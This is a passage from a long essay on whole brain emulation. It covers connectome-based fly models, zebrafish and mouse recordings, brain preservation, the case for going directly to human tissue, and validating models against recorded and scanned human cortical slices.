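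Some of the successes were not obvious from the connectome. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons in the antennae contact the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. The second group probably has less effect because it also excites neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron. The model also predicted that taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, although earlier research had suggested that they attract flies to food. When the team activated them in living flies, the flies were less likely to extend the proboscis towards weak sugar but still did so for strong sugar, as the model had predicted.

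The team also checked that the real connection strengths mattered. Stimulating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in every run with the real strengths, but in only one run out of 100 when they shuffled the strengths at random.

The 91 per cent figure makes the model look slightly better than it is. Many of the predictions came from a screen in which the team activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and checked whether the fly lifted its proboscis. The model was right about 101 of them. But only 14 types had an effect, so a model that always predicted "no effect" would have been right about 92, or 87 per cent. Without the screen, Shiu and colleagues give an accuracy of 84 per cent. The most impressive result from the screen is that the model predicted an effect for 11 types and 10 of them had one.

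The model's failures had identifiable causes. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so an inhibitory neuron has nothing to suppress. The model missed the roles of two cell types in feeding, Phantom and Usnea. Phantom may work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Disrupting an enzyme that Usnea cells need to process neuropeptides impaired feeding much as silencing those cells does. Shiu and colleagues conclude that the model will do badly wherever neuromodulation, signalling outside synapses or constant background inhibition is important.

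The neuropeptide failure resembles the worm result, so it is probably a weakness of emulating from wiring alone rather than a quirk of one species. The background problem should also carry over, and would be worse in human cortex, which is always active. The single constant, by contrast, may have worked because wiring varies little from fly to fly.

In March 2026, Andregg announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the San Francisco company Eon Systems had used the same model to control a simulated fly body, and claimed "91% behavior accuracy". Shiu and colleagues had reported the same share of correct predictions for the model without a body. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), does not separately compare the embodied fly's behaviour with that of living flies.

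In Eon Systems' fly simulation, events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the corresponding sensory neurons in the brain model. After each 15 milliseconds of simulated time, the program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, and converts it into commands such as "turn" or "groom". Controllers that Eon's engineers had trained to imitate real flies then move the legs, and the movement changes what the simulated fly senses next. Eon used only a handful of a fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, and the engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affected the body. The visual system was connected but had little influence on behaviour. Eon cautioned that the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour.

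Outside researchers were harsher. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the Janelia researcher Srinivas Turaga said that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested testing, as a control, whether a randomly wired connectome produces the same behaviour. Philip Shiu, who heads engineering at Eon, agreed that the model is not a full copy of a fly and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. The Transmitter reported that Eon had trained its system by deep reinforcement learning, whereas Eon's account mentions imitation learning and hand-chosen settings. On either account, the natural gait comes from the trained controller and is not evidence about the brain.

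The brain model did influence some behavior, such as when the fly turned, stopped to groom or began to feed. These effects would be worth testing against a shuffled connectome, as Shiu and colleagues did for MN9.

Research on the fly has also shown how much a brain-only model can leave out. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports on a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in June 2026, showing that distributed local circuits jointly coordinate behaviour. Eon's brain model omits the nerve cord, so its trained controllers had to stand in for some of these circuits.

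### The zebrafish and the mouse

The larval zebrafish, which is not in Sandberg and Bostrom's sequence, fills the large gap between the fly and the mouse. It is a vertebrate with roughly 100,000 neurons and a transparent brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a recording of more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish, sampled about once a second for two hours. In 2025 they expected a connectome of the same fish within a year or so. Modellers would then have both the activity and the wiring of most of one vertebrate brain.

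Early results suggest that one fish's wiring may help predict neural activity in other fish. Vishwanathan and colleagues built a simple model from the wiring of about 3,000 neurons in one fish's brainstem, and it correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. The model covered a small, well-understood circuit for holding the eyes still, so the result may not extend to circuits that differ more between individuals.

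The mouse sample that combines recordings with wiring is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex studied by the MICrONS consortium. The consortium's researchers recorded about 75,000 excitatory neurons for a total of nearly 20 hours over six days, and software later found 523 million synapses in the same tissue.

By January 2025, people had proofread only about 1,700 of the cube's axons. The recordings sampled activity 6 to 10 times a second, too slowly to show individual spikes, and did not cover inhibitory neurons. The cube also receives many signals from outside its borders, and modellers have to supply these.

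A model fitted to mouse recordings can still have errors that only a different kind of measurement reveals. Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute built a detailed model of about 52,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex and adjusted its connections until the firing matched recordings. Rimehaug and colleagues later found that the model did not match the pattern of electrical currents at different depths of the cortex. To correct this, they had to change connection strengths and add feedback from other areas. These corrections are specific to mouse visual cortex, but models of other brains also need to be checked against an independent kind of measurement.

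A model can even predict recorded activity accurately without any data on the brain's wiring. Wang and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex. It predicted how the neurons would respond to new films, and the team could adapt it to new mice by retraining only its input and output stages. By the definitions used for brain emulation, the network is a simulation however well it predicts, and it cannot show whether the same activity could be derived from a scan.

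The largest mouse model demonstrates computing capacity more than biological accuracy. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese collaborators announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They built it from databases of cell types and connections, not from a scan of one mouse's cortex. It also leaves out most of the brain's neurons, because about 52 million of the mouse's 70 million are in the cerebellum. A mouse emulation would have to include those and connect them correctly to the rest of the brain.

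None of these mouse projects used the scanned structure of neurons alone to predict what each neuron would do, then checked the predictions against recordings. This is the critical test Zanichelli and colleagues have in mind, and it has not yet been done.

### Preserving a brain and its memories

The trained-animal test can also fail before scanning begins, because the memory may be lost if the tissue decays after death or the preserving chemicals distort it. The Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit, offered prizes for preserving a whole mammalian brain well enough to trace its connections. Researchers at the company 21st Century Medicine won the small-mammal prize in 2016 with a rabbit brain and the large-mammal prize in 2018 with a pig brain.

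They used a method called aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. They pumped glutaraldehyde, which locks proteins in place, through the blood vessels, then gradually added a high concentration of antifreeze. This let them cool the brains to about −135 °C, at which they become a glass-like solid without damaging ice crystals. After rewarming the brains, they took samples from different regions, and electron microscope images showed neurons and synapses intact enough to trace.

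The basic chemistry appears to work across mammals. The pig result is more relevant to humans because a pig's brain is large and folded, so the chemicals have to travel further through it. But the researchers treated healthy animals under controlled conditions. A person who dies after a long illness may have blocked or damaged blood vessels, and any delay before treatment lets the tissue deteriorate. Strong glutaraldehyde fixation can also make it harder for antibodies to bind to their target proteins, which could interfere with scanning methods that use antibody labels to identify receptors.

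The judges assessed structure, and nobody had tested the animals' memories beforehand. Without emulating an animal, a team on the direct route could test whether a memory survives preservation and scanning. It could teach two groups of mice different things, preserve their brains, scan a region known to store what they learned, and ask modellers to tell the groups apart from the scans alone. To find out whether a model could use the memory, the team would need an emulation that could perceive a cue, recall what it had learned and act on it.

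## Arguments for going straight to human tissue

Nobody seems to have published an outright defence of the direct route. Even researchers who want a human emulation as soon as possible usually want someone to emulate an animal first. Anyone who argues for skipping animals has to combine four separate claims: findings in animals often fail to hold in humans, emulating animals first takes time and money, emulated animals might suffer, and governments might ban emulating mammals.

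### The nearest thing to a direct route

David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as "davidad", has come closest. In 2023 he presented a plan at a workshop near Oxford run by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes ambitious technologies. The organisers wanted to know whether anyone could emulate a human brain soon enough to make advanced AI safer, and Dalrymple assumed there were about ten years to do it. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), he proposed to tackle translation with experiments on slices of human brain and organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from human cells.

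He and others explained the organoid step in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written discussion whose participants included Anders Sandberg and the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart. An organoid can be small enough for a microscope to record all of it while its neurons fire. Researchers would then slice and scan it and check whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recording. They could repeat this many times on human neurons without anyone's brain. One participant objected that an organoid as a whole does nothing, so it has no behaviour to compare with the model's, whereas a worm can learn where to forage.

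Dalrymple did not propose doing without animals. When the organiser asked what he would start in his first week with $1 billion, his list included finishing the worm emulation. It did not include a fly, a fish or a mouse, but a first-week list is weak evidence of what he would have left out later.

Others at the workshop wanted to move faster. Robert McIntyre, of the brain preservation company Nectome, discussed uploading a human brain within five years and thought someone could scan every synapse in a year for less than $100 million. He still stressed the importance of experimenting on simpler brains first. Another group won a small grant to find the simplest set of neurons it could emulate, confirm that the emulation had captured a memory, and scale up from there. Its candidates included a slice of tissue as well as the smallest suitable organism, so it might have begun without emulating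 a whole animal.

Most people working on emulation put small animals first, as Schons does. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student at Harvard and MIT, calls the worm the most promising and scientifically grounded starting point, because biologists have had its complete wiring for decades and still can't emulate it. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

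### Human, monkey and mouse neurons

The scientific argument for the direct route is that a method tuned on animals may be wrong for people. According to van Loo, Bak and colleagues, in *What makes the human brain special*, findings about neurons in other species often don't carry over to the human brain, as the failure rate of trials for neurological treatments shows. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which campaigns against animal experiments, puts the failure rate at 98 per cent for new Alzheimer's drugs that reached clinical trials between 2004 and 2021 (*Physicians Committee Advocates for Human-Based Neurology Research*, 2026).

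Drug trials are a poor guide to emulation, though. Mice do not naturally develop Alzheimer's disease, so a drug that works in mice can fail in people because the disease researchers induced in the mice differs from the human one, even if mouse and human neurons work in much the same way. Direct comparisons of mouse and human brain tissue are more relevant.

Some of these concern wiring. Wildenberg and colleagues reconstructed 15,748 synapses in the visual cortex of adult macaques and mice, and found that macaque neurons received two to five times fewer synapses than similar mouse neurons. Loomba and colleagues used electron microscopy to compare mouse, macaque and human cortex, and found about 2.5 times as many interneurons in the human samples as in the mouse. Interneurons are mostly inhibitory cells that connect to others nearby. Much of the extra inhibition in humans went to other interneurons,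 which formed a larger network among themselves, so the main excitatory cells, called pyramidal neurons, did not receive far more inhibition than in the mouse.

A team that scaled up a mouse circuit by adding interneurons in the mouse pattern would get this wrong. But the human evidence comes from very few people, which makes it hard to separate what is typical of humans from what is peculiar to one patient. In The Transmitter's *Of mice and human interneurons*, Moritz Helmstaedter, in whose laboratory Loomba worked, said he wanted to analyse hundreds of human samples rather than a handful.

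The monkey does not always fall between the mouse and the human. The macaque neurons Wildenberg studied had fewer synapses than the mouse's, but van Loo and colleagues report that human pyramidal neurons receive more synapses than those of other species, particularly in layers 2 and 3, near the surface of the cortex. According to a 2018 report on preLights, a site where researchers discuss new preprints, Seeman and colleagues recorded from pairs of cells and found that excitatory neurons in these layers connect to each other more often in human cortex than in mouse visual cortex.

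Some of this may come from how laboratories measure connections. Seeman's team found that the chance of a connection depends strongly on the distance between two cells, and that their mouse figure was higher than an earlier one. A laboratory that records from closer pairs will find more connections in any species. Counting synapses in images and testing pairs with electrodes are also different measurements, so the macaque and human results need not conflict.

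The evidence on ion channels is stronger, because it covers more species. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues recorded from large pyramidal neurons in layer 5, deep in the cortex, in ten mammals, ranging from a shrew to a human. Across nine of them, larger neurons let more current through each unit of membrane area. This compensated for the lower density of neurons in larger brains, so the conductance in a given volume of cortex stayed about the same. Human neurons were the exception, with much lower conductance through voltage-gated potassium and HCN channels, which affect how a neuron sums its inputs and when it fires.

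This is a problem for the standard plan because the nine species that followed the rule included macaques. A team that worked its way from mouse to macaque would have grown more confident in the rule with each species it added, and would then have been wrong when it used neuron size to predict the properties of human cells.

In tissue that surgeons had removed from patients, Gidon and colleagues found that the dendrites of human pyramidal neurons from layers 2 and 3 produced a kind of calcium-driven electrical spike that nobody had described in rodents. An ordinary spike is all-or-none, but these were largest when the input just reached the threshold and shrank as the input grew. A dendrite with this property can respond to either of two inputs alone and stay nearly silent when both arrive together. Neuroscientists had generally assumed that this calculation, known as "exclusive or", needed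 a network of several neurons.

The anatomical differences are milder. Van Loo and colleagues report that the upper layers make up about 50 per cent of the cortex's thickness in humans, 46 per cent in other primates, 36 per cent in carnivores and 19 per cent in rodents. By this measure monkeys, unlike mice, are a good stand-in for humans. The same researchers also report that human astrocytes, a type of glial cell, are ten times larger than those of rodents, which could matter if an emulation has to include glia.

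The usual argument for an animal stage, that it tests the method and modellers can replace the mouse's values with human ones afterwards, holds only where the same equations describe both species. For the channels that Beaulieu-Laroche measured, a modeller can keep the equations and change the numbers, because human neurons have the same types of channel in different amounts. But Gidon found spikes that shrink as their input grows. If the neuron model has no term for this effect, no choice of parameters will produce it, so somebody has to discover it in human cells and add it to the model.

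But either discovery requires recording from human tissue, and a team that emulates a mouse first can do that too. The species differences are therefore a good reason to add human experiments, but a much weaker reason to drop the animals. Van Loo and colleagues, who argue for studying human tissue, still say that animal models have their own advantages and that the choice depends on the question.

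How much an animal stage can test also depends on which part of the method is in doubt. Schons argues that slicing, imaging and tracing work similarly across species, whereas methods for recording activity often need to be reinvented for each one. A mouse emulation would therefore be good preparation for scanning a human brain but much less useful for learning to measure its activity. Thiergart also doubted that lessons from a smaller-brained animal would transfer reliably, but she expected at least some to, and thought such work would definitely help develop the technology.

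Failure at the animal stage is also stronger evidence about a human emulation than success is. If a mouse emulation has seizures or cannot recall what the mouse had learned, the cause is probably a missing molecule, a bad inference rule or an accumulation of small errors, and a human emulation built the same way would probably have the same fault. If the mouse emulation works, the human one could still fail because of something that only human neurons do.

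Researchers can now also do some studies in people that once required animals. During neurosurgery, they can sometimes record from single neurons while the patient is awake. According to The Transmitter, this lets them carry out in humans the kinds of studies that revealed how circuits work in animals, and study abilities that no animal has, such as language. It adds that these recordings are cumbersome, expensive and limited to a small number of patients. Researchers can use them to check parts of a human model, but not to show in advance whether the method yields a working brain.

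### What skipping the mouse would save

A team might reasonably accept the extra risk of skipping an animal stage if that stage were very expensive. But the mouse is cheap compared with the human, both in the connectome budgets quoted earlier and in other estimates.

| Estimate | Mouse | Human | Mouse as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome budget, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* | $1 billion | $100 billion | 1% |
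| First connectome, Schons | low hundreds of millions | about $100 billion | under 0.5% |
| First convincing emulation, Schons | about $1 billion | tens of billions | roughly 1 to 5% |

Schons's two human figures are inconsistent, since an emulation cannot cost less than the connectome it contains. His connectome figure scales up the cost of a mouse connectome a thousandfold at today's prices for microscopes and storage, while his emulation figure is an optimistic forecast for the late 2040s. One of his charts also marks $1 billion and $10 billion as budgets at which he thinks a human connectome project would become viable. At $1 billion, a human connectome would cost about one cent per neuron, while proofreading a single rodent neuron currently costs about $1,000.

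Suppose emulating a mouse brain costs $1 billion and emulating a human brain costs $30 billion. If the human attempt fails because the scan missed an important molecule, the team must start again with another brain, since scanning destroys the first. Emulating the mouse first therefore saves money on average if it lowers the chance of having to repeat the human attempt by more than about three percentage points (1/30). Fifteen years of work on the worm have not produced a complete emulation, so the chance that a first human attempt would fail is surely many times higher than 3%.

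Some of the money spent on scanning a mouse brain would also help pay for a human scan, which would need the same microscopes. Schons expects the first mouse connectome to cost hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones tens of millions, because the cost of the first includes the microscopes.

The calculation depends on the mouse emulation being cheap. Schons says it could easily cost ten times his estimate. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, put the cost of proofreading a mouse connectome by hand at $7 billion to $21 billion, on top of $200 million to $300 million for imaging. If a mouse emulation cost $10 billion and the human one still cost $30 billion, the mouse stage would have to lower the chance of repeating the human emulation by 33 percentage points to recover its cost. There would then be a respectable cost argument for skipping the mouse. That argument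 depends largely on whether software such as PATHFINDER replaces human proofreaders, and if it doesn't, a human connectome will be unaffordable too.

Saving time is a better argument for skipping animals than saving money. The McGovern Institute reports estimates that a complete mouse wiring map will take another 10 to 15 years. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is funding a project that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. A team otherwise ready to scan a human brain would not want to wait for the mouse map.

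A human scan is unlikely to be ready, however, because it needs far more equipment than a mouse scan. Dalrymple's estimate starts from a central nervous system of 1,400 cubic centimetres, which expansion microscopy enlarges elevenfold in every direction, to about 1.9 cubic metres. A light-sheet microscope, which illuminates a thin layer of tissue at a time, images about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second. Scanning everything would take 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds, or about 600,000 microscopes running for ten years. At $200,000 each, the microscopes would cost $120 billion. A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse brain, so the same microscopes could image a mouse in a little over a day. Preparing the tissue and testing the model would take longer, but anyone equipped to scan a human would have time to do a mouse as well.

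Sandberg and Bostrom's gap of 11 to 19 years between mouse and human emulations is the time needed for computing to become cheaper. The human model would need the same computer whether or not anyone had emulated a mouse. If computing power is the obstacle, the team can emulate a mouse while it waits, and skipping that stage saves no time. An animal stage delays the human stage only if everything else needed for the human emulation is ready.

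The workshop's organisers hoped that human emulations might arrive in time to reduce the risk from advanced AI, and a delay of even a few years could defeat that purpose. Someone who only wants to be emulated after death has less reason to rush, because a brain preserved as a glass-like solid can probably be stored while others test the method on mice.

### Sparing emulated animals

Sandberg and Bostrom thought it conceivable that people would eventually extend their concern for animal welfare to emulated animals. An emulation that reproduces whatever causes pain in a mouse may be in pain itself, and an early, faulty one might be in pain for reasons that would never arise in a living mouse. There could also be many of them, because developers would correct and rerun a model perhaps thousands of times, and programs are easy to copy. Someone who took this seriously might want to make as few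 emulated animals as possible, and going straight to human tissue makes none.

But the same reasoning applies to people. Anyone who thinks a faulty mouse emulation could suffer has at least as much reason to think a faulty human one could, and a team that skipped the mouse would first discover its mistakes in a human emulation. Alan Jasanoff, a neuroscientist at MIT who is sceptical that anyone could transfer a mind to a computer, asks how a virtual consciousness could escape the virtual equivalents of biological suffering. Whether the direct route would reduce suffering overall depends on how many faulty emulations each route would create and how badly off they would be.

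The welfare argument is weakest for the worm and the fly, whose capacity to suffer is most doubtful, and strongest for the monkey, the last stage before the human. At most, it supports skipping the monkey. For mice, a team could meet much of the concern by limiting the number of copies and the length of each run, and by stopping a run at the first sign of distress.

Animal emulations could also spare living animals. Sandberg and Bostrom expected strong demand for virtual test animals, because researchers could use them to test medical hypotheses faster and more cheaply, and perhaps avoid some of the controversy over animal testing. A team that skipped animal emulation would still need mice and other animals for its tissue experiments. Someone mainly concerned with the welfare of animals, living and emulated, would have to weigh the thousands of emulated mice that developers might create against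 the much larger number of living mice that a good emulation might replace.

### Rules that cover only animals

Governments could accidentally push developers to emulate a human brain without emulating other mammals first. Suppose a legislature bans the emulation of nonhuman mammals because it is alarmed by the idea of an emulated monkey suffering. A team that has emulated a fish could then lawfully either stop or try a human brain. If it has investors to satisfy or competitors to worry about, it may well try the human brain, without the warning that emulating a mouse or monkey might have given.

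Lawmakers who borrowed the language of existing rules could easily, without intending to, regulate animal emulations more strictly than human ones. The European Union's directive on laboratory animals applies to live nonhuman vertebrates and live cephalopods, such as octopuses. The main American regulations on research with people define a human subject as a living individual. An emulation of a dead donor's brain fits neither definition. If legislators extended the animal rules to emulated animals but left the human rules unchanged, a mouse emulation would need permission and a human one might not.

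Other rules would still apply to obtaining the brain. Van Loo and colleagues list informed consent, ethical procurement of tissue and donor privacy among the requirements for research on human tissue. These requirements protect the donor, but they don't cover what a company may do with a running model of the donor's brain, how many copies it may make, or when it must switch one off.

A better rule would be at least as strict about human emulations as about animal ones. It could also require a tested emulation of another mammal before anyone ran a human one, much as regulators have traditionally expected animal data before the first human trial of a drug. A ban on emulating any mammal, including humans, would delay human emulation but would also avoid the perverse incentive to skip the animal stages.

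Governments have begun to move away from animal experiments for reasons unrelated to emulation. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a plan to phase out animal testing requirements for monoclonal antibodies, a large class of drugs, and for some other medicines. It wants companies to rely more on computer models and laboratory-grown human tissue. Later that month the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) said it would give priority to human-based research and reduce its use of animals. In March 2026 the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine was pressing the NIH's institutes for neurological disease and ageing to phase out research on nonhuman primates.

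These policies could indirectly favor either the direct route or emulating animals first. More money for organoids and human tissue would help a team on the direct route test its methods. Fewer experiments on monkeys would mean fewer recordings from the animal whose cortical layers most resemble ours, making a monkey emulation harder to build and check. But a good mouse emulation is a computer model that could replace living mice, so the same policies might help fund one.

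A gap in the rules would matter most if progress were sudden. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this was possible if computing power was not the last obstacle. Relatively small projects could then move quickly from simple to complex brains, and the public would have little time to consider the possibility of human emulation. If scanning capacity were scarce, however, the pace would depend on how much someone was willing to spend, which would give governments and large investors more control.

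Nobody can yet translate a scan into a faithful model or afford to scan a whole human brain. As long as a scan costs $100 billion, no small team could surprise anyone with a human emulation. Running the model is less of a barrier. Schons estimates that the simplest simulation would need about 20 graphics processors for a mouse brain and about 20,000 for a human one, which a large technology company could afford.

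The position would change if someone mapped a whole human brain for another purpose, such as medical research, before anyone had learned to translate scans. The expensive scanning would then already be done. A group that worked out how to translate a fish brain could try the same software on the human map straight away, needing only the data and the computers. Emulating a mouse first would require a mouse scan of similar quality and time to test the result, and the group could not get permission if animal emulation were banned.

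Legislators are likely to draft the first rules well before then, when people can emulate only animals and a human emulation seems decades away. A law that mentions only animals would look sensible at that point. If legislators wait to correct it until a human emulation is plainly possible, a sudden advance could leave them no time to do so.

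## Testing models against living human brain slices

Surgery would supply most of the human neurons that a team on the direct route records and scans. To reach a tumour or the source of a patient's seizures, surgeons often have to remove cortex that looks healthy, and a laboratory can use that tissue if the patient consents.

### How the test would work

Technicians cut the tissue into slices a fraction of a millimetre thick and keep them in an oxygenated solution. In *Local Connectivity and Synaptic Dynamics in Mouse and Human Neocortex* (2021), Campagnola, Seeman and colleagues used 350-micrometre slices, thick enough to keep many connections between neighbouring cells and thin enough for oxygen to soak through.

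Experimenters then attach patch-clamp pipettes to several neighbouring neurons, make each neuron fire in turn and record how the others respond. They repeat each stimulus many times to measure the noise, and they disturb the slice with drugs or light. They can also use the pipettes to fill the neurons with a stain called biocytin, to find the same cells later under a microscope. Finally, they fix the slice, scan it with an electron microscope and trace the neurons.

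The test begins when the experimenters give the scan, without the recordings, to a group of modellers. The modellers predict how each recorded neuron responded to each stimulus, using rules they worked out from earlier slices. Those slices should come from other patients, because rules learned from the same person's tissue might fit that person's quirks and fail on other people's tissue.

The predictions pass if their errors are no larger than the noise in the recordings. They should also beat a simple guess, such as the average response for that type of cell. If a model fails this second test, as the worm model described earlier did, the scan has not improved its predictions.

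Laboratories have carried out nearly all of these steps on human tissue, but nobody appears to have taken a single human sample through all of them. The missing step is the prediction, which is also missing in mice, although mouse researchers have come closer.

### Keeping the slice alive

The tissue starts to deteriorate as soon as it leaves the patient. *Human brain slice cultures* (Joseph, Vasilikos and colleagues, 2025) reports that freshly cut slices last several hours, while slices kept in culture last days to weeks. Researchers check a cultured slice's health by testing whether its neurons still fire and respond to each other, and by staining it to count dead cells. *Modeling the Human Brain With ex vivo Slices and in vitro Organoids* (Nogueira, Garcez and colleagues, 2022) divides culture methods into short-term (up to ten days) and long-term (30 days or more).

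The extra time matters most for optogenetics, because researchers have to infect the slice with a virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive protein, then wait while the cells make it. Nogueira and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which Andersson and colleagues used light to control neurons in cultured human slices. They also cite work that used the same approach to give human neurons a fluorescent activity indicator, which lets researchers follow many cells at once under a microscope.

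Andrews and colleagues (2024) made neurons in slices of human hippocampus light-sensitive and placed the slices on a dense grid of electrodes. They made the slices overactive in several ways, and light reduced the network's firing. Their aim was to treat epilepsy, but stimulating neurons with light is also the kind of perturbation that a validation test needs. They did not predict the response from a scan.

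Nogueira and colleagues note that a cultured slice's network remodels itself after cutting. This need not spoil the test, since the scan comes at the end and shows the wiring as it was during the last recordings. But a rule learned from remodelled tissue may not hold for a brain preserved soon after death. A careful team would also record from fresh slices and check that its rules worked in both kinds.

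### Recordings of human connections

Campagnola and colleagues ran 1,853 experiments at the Allen Institute, 208 of them on human tissue from the frontal and temporal cortex and the rest on the visual cortex of mice. In each experiment they recorded from up to eight neurons at once. They made one neuron fire eight times, at rates from 10 to 200 spikes a second, to see whether its synapses grew stronger or weaker with use. After a pause, they made it fire four more times to see how far the synapses had recovered.

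| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 1,645 | 208 |
| Possible connections tested | 20,287 | 2,546 |
| Connections found | 1,466 | 199 |
| Share connected | 7.2% | 7.8% |

The human experiments therefore found about one connection each. At that rate, a team would have to scan about 200 slices to get 200 human connections with both a recording and a scan. Recording from more cells at once would greatly reduce the number of slices needed. Ten neurons have 90 possible connections among them, and at a connection rate of 7.8 per cent, about seven of those would exist.

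The survey also shows why a scan may be right even when it disagrees with a recording: slicing cuts some axons, and electrical noise hides weak responses. Campagnola and colleagues estimated from their mouse data that cut axons had lowered the measured connection rate by only 5 to 10 per cent for cells within 200 micrometres of each other. Noise had a much larger effect, particularly on inhibitory connections. Once they corrected for all the biases, the estimated rates rose two- to threefold, so the recordings had probably caught only a third to a half of the connections. An electron microscope would show many of the missed connections, and experimenters could then recheck the recordings for faint responses.

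Campagnola and colleagues also built a model of each synapse. It treats neurotransmitter release as random and has a few adjustable parameters, which they set to the values that best explained the recordings. When they ran the model, it reproduced the strength of the real synapse's responses almost perfectly, but it was worse at reproducing how the responses changed with use. In bursts of 50 spikes a second, the change from the first response to the second was half as large in the model as in the tissue.

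Fitting each model to the synapse it was meant to reproduce made this test easier than the one an emulation would face. The results are still useful as an upper limit on accuracy. If a model fitted to the recordings gets the second spike in a burst wrong, a model built from a scan will probably do no better until somebody improves the equations.

One of their human results could help modellers infer function from structure. In layers 2 and 3 of human cortex, a synapse's behaviour depended on how deep its neurons lay. Near the surface, the second of two responses was about as large as the first, while in the deepest part it was much weaker. They measured this in 85 human connections between excitatory cells and 19 from excitatory to inhibitory cells. Any scan shows how deep a neuron lies, so a modeller could use the rule without further measurements. The mouse data showed no such trend, but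 the mouse tissue came from a different part of the cortex and included only 19 connections between excitatory cells in these layers.

The largest study of wiring in human slices came from the Charité hospital in Berlin. Tidwell's *When thoughts flow in one direction* reports that Peng and colleagues used tissue from 23 people who had undergone surgery for epilepsy, and kept it active for up to two days in a nutrient solution. They recorded from up to ten neurons at a time, with two sets of equipment running in parallel, and tested about 7,200 possible connections among nearly 1,170 neurons.

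*Directed and acyclic synaptic connectivity in the human layer 2-3 cortical microcircuit* reports that signals between neighbouring human neurons mostly travel one way. According to its abstract, two-way connections were about as common as chance predicts. For example, if any neuron had a one in ten chance of connecting to a given neighbour, chance alone would link one pair in a hundred in both directions. In mice, Campagnola and colleagues found two-way connections three to five times more often than chance predicts, at least when they pooled different types of cell.

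To see whether this difference in wiring matters, Peng's team trained artificial networks to recognise spoken digits. A network wired on the human pattern needed 150 neurons to do as well as a mouse-patterned network with 380. Performance on a machine-learning task is weak evidence of what the human circuit does. The wiring statistics are more useful for validation, because they give anyone who scans human temporal cortex an independent check. A reconstruction full of two-way connections would probably contain tracing errors.

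### Matching a recorded synapse to its image

None of these recordings came with an electron microscope scan of the same synapses, although researchers had managed this for a human connection as early as 2008. *Complex Events Initiated by Individual Spikes in the Human Cerebral Cortex* describes a pyramidal neuron that excited a basket cell, a type of inhibitory neuron. A single spike in the pyramidal neuron made the basket cell fire in 74 per cent of trials and produced a smaller rise in its voltage in the other 26 per cent. The researchers then traced the axon under a light microscope to six contacts with the basket cell's dendrites and confirmed with an electron microscope that all six were synapses.

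It has been possible for 18 years to record a human connection and then look at it. The researchers did not calculate the 74 per cent from the six synapses. That would have required a rule for converting a synapse's size into its strength, and knowledge of how the basket cell adds up its inputs and when it fires.

In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, Holler, Köstinger and colleagues (2021) found such a rule in mice. They recorded from pairs of connected pyramidal neurons in slices of cortex, then used light and electron microscopes to find and measure all the likely synapses between each pair. The strength of a connection rose in proportion to the size of its synapses. A modeller could use this rule to improve on the fly model, which only counted synapses, by adding up their areas instead. A connection with two large synapses could then be stronger than one with three small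 ones.

The experiment also showed a limit to what can be inferred from a synapse's size. According to the University of Zurich, where the team worked, neuroscientists had believed that a synapse releases at most one packet of neurotransmitter per spike. The team showed that each synapse has several sites that can release packets at the same time.

Suppose a synapse has n release sites, each of which releases a packet with probability p, and each packet changes the receiving cell's voltage by q. The average response is n × p × q, and the typical variation from one spike to the next, as a fraction of that average, is √((1 − p)/(n × p)). A synapse with 3 sites and a release probability of 0.8 has an average response of 2.4q, and so does a synapse with 12 sites and a probability of 0.2. But the first synapse's response varies by about 29 per cent and the second's by about 58 per cent, a difference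 that is lost in a rule that gives only the average strength.

Campagnola and colleagues found that human synapses between excitatory neurons were far more reliable than the mouse equivalents, and that a synapse's variability depended more on its release probability than on its number of release sites. Release probability depends on molecules and on calcium, which electron micrographs do not show. A team could try to predict it by staining the slice for particular proteins and using expansion microscopy. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest recording from neurons, mapping the receptors at their synapses and finding the smallest set of molecular markers that predicts how a synapse behaves.

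Nobody seems to have repeated Holler's experiment on human synapses. Doing so would be one of the easiest ways to make the direct route more credible, because all the necessary techniques already work on human slices.

### The largest scanned human sample

A much larger scan of human tissue exists, but without recordings. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes a piece of temporal cortex that surgeons removed from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach a lesion in the hippocampus underneath. The team fixed and stained the tissue, cut it into 5,019 sections averaging 34 nanometres thick, and photographed each one at a resolution of 4 nanometres. The images take up 1.4 petabytes.

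The sample is a slab about 3 millimetres long and 0.17 millimetres thick that runs through all six layers of the cortex. It contains about 57,000 cells, including 16,087 neurons and twice as many glia. Software detected about 150 million synapses.

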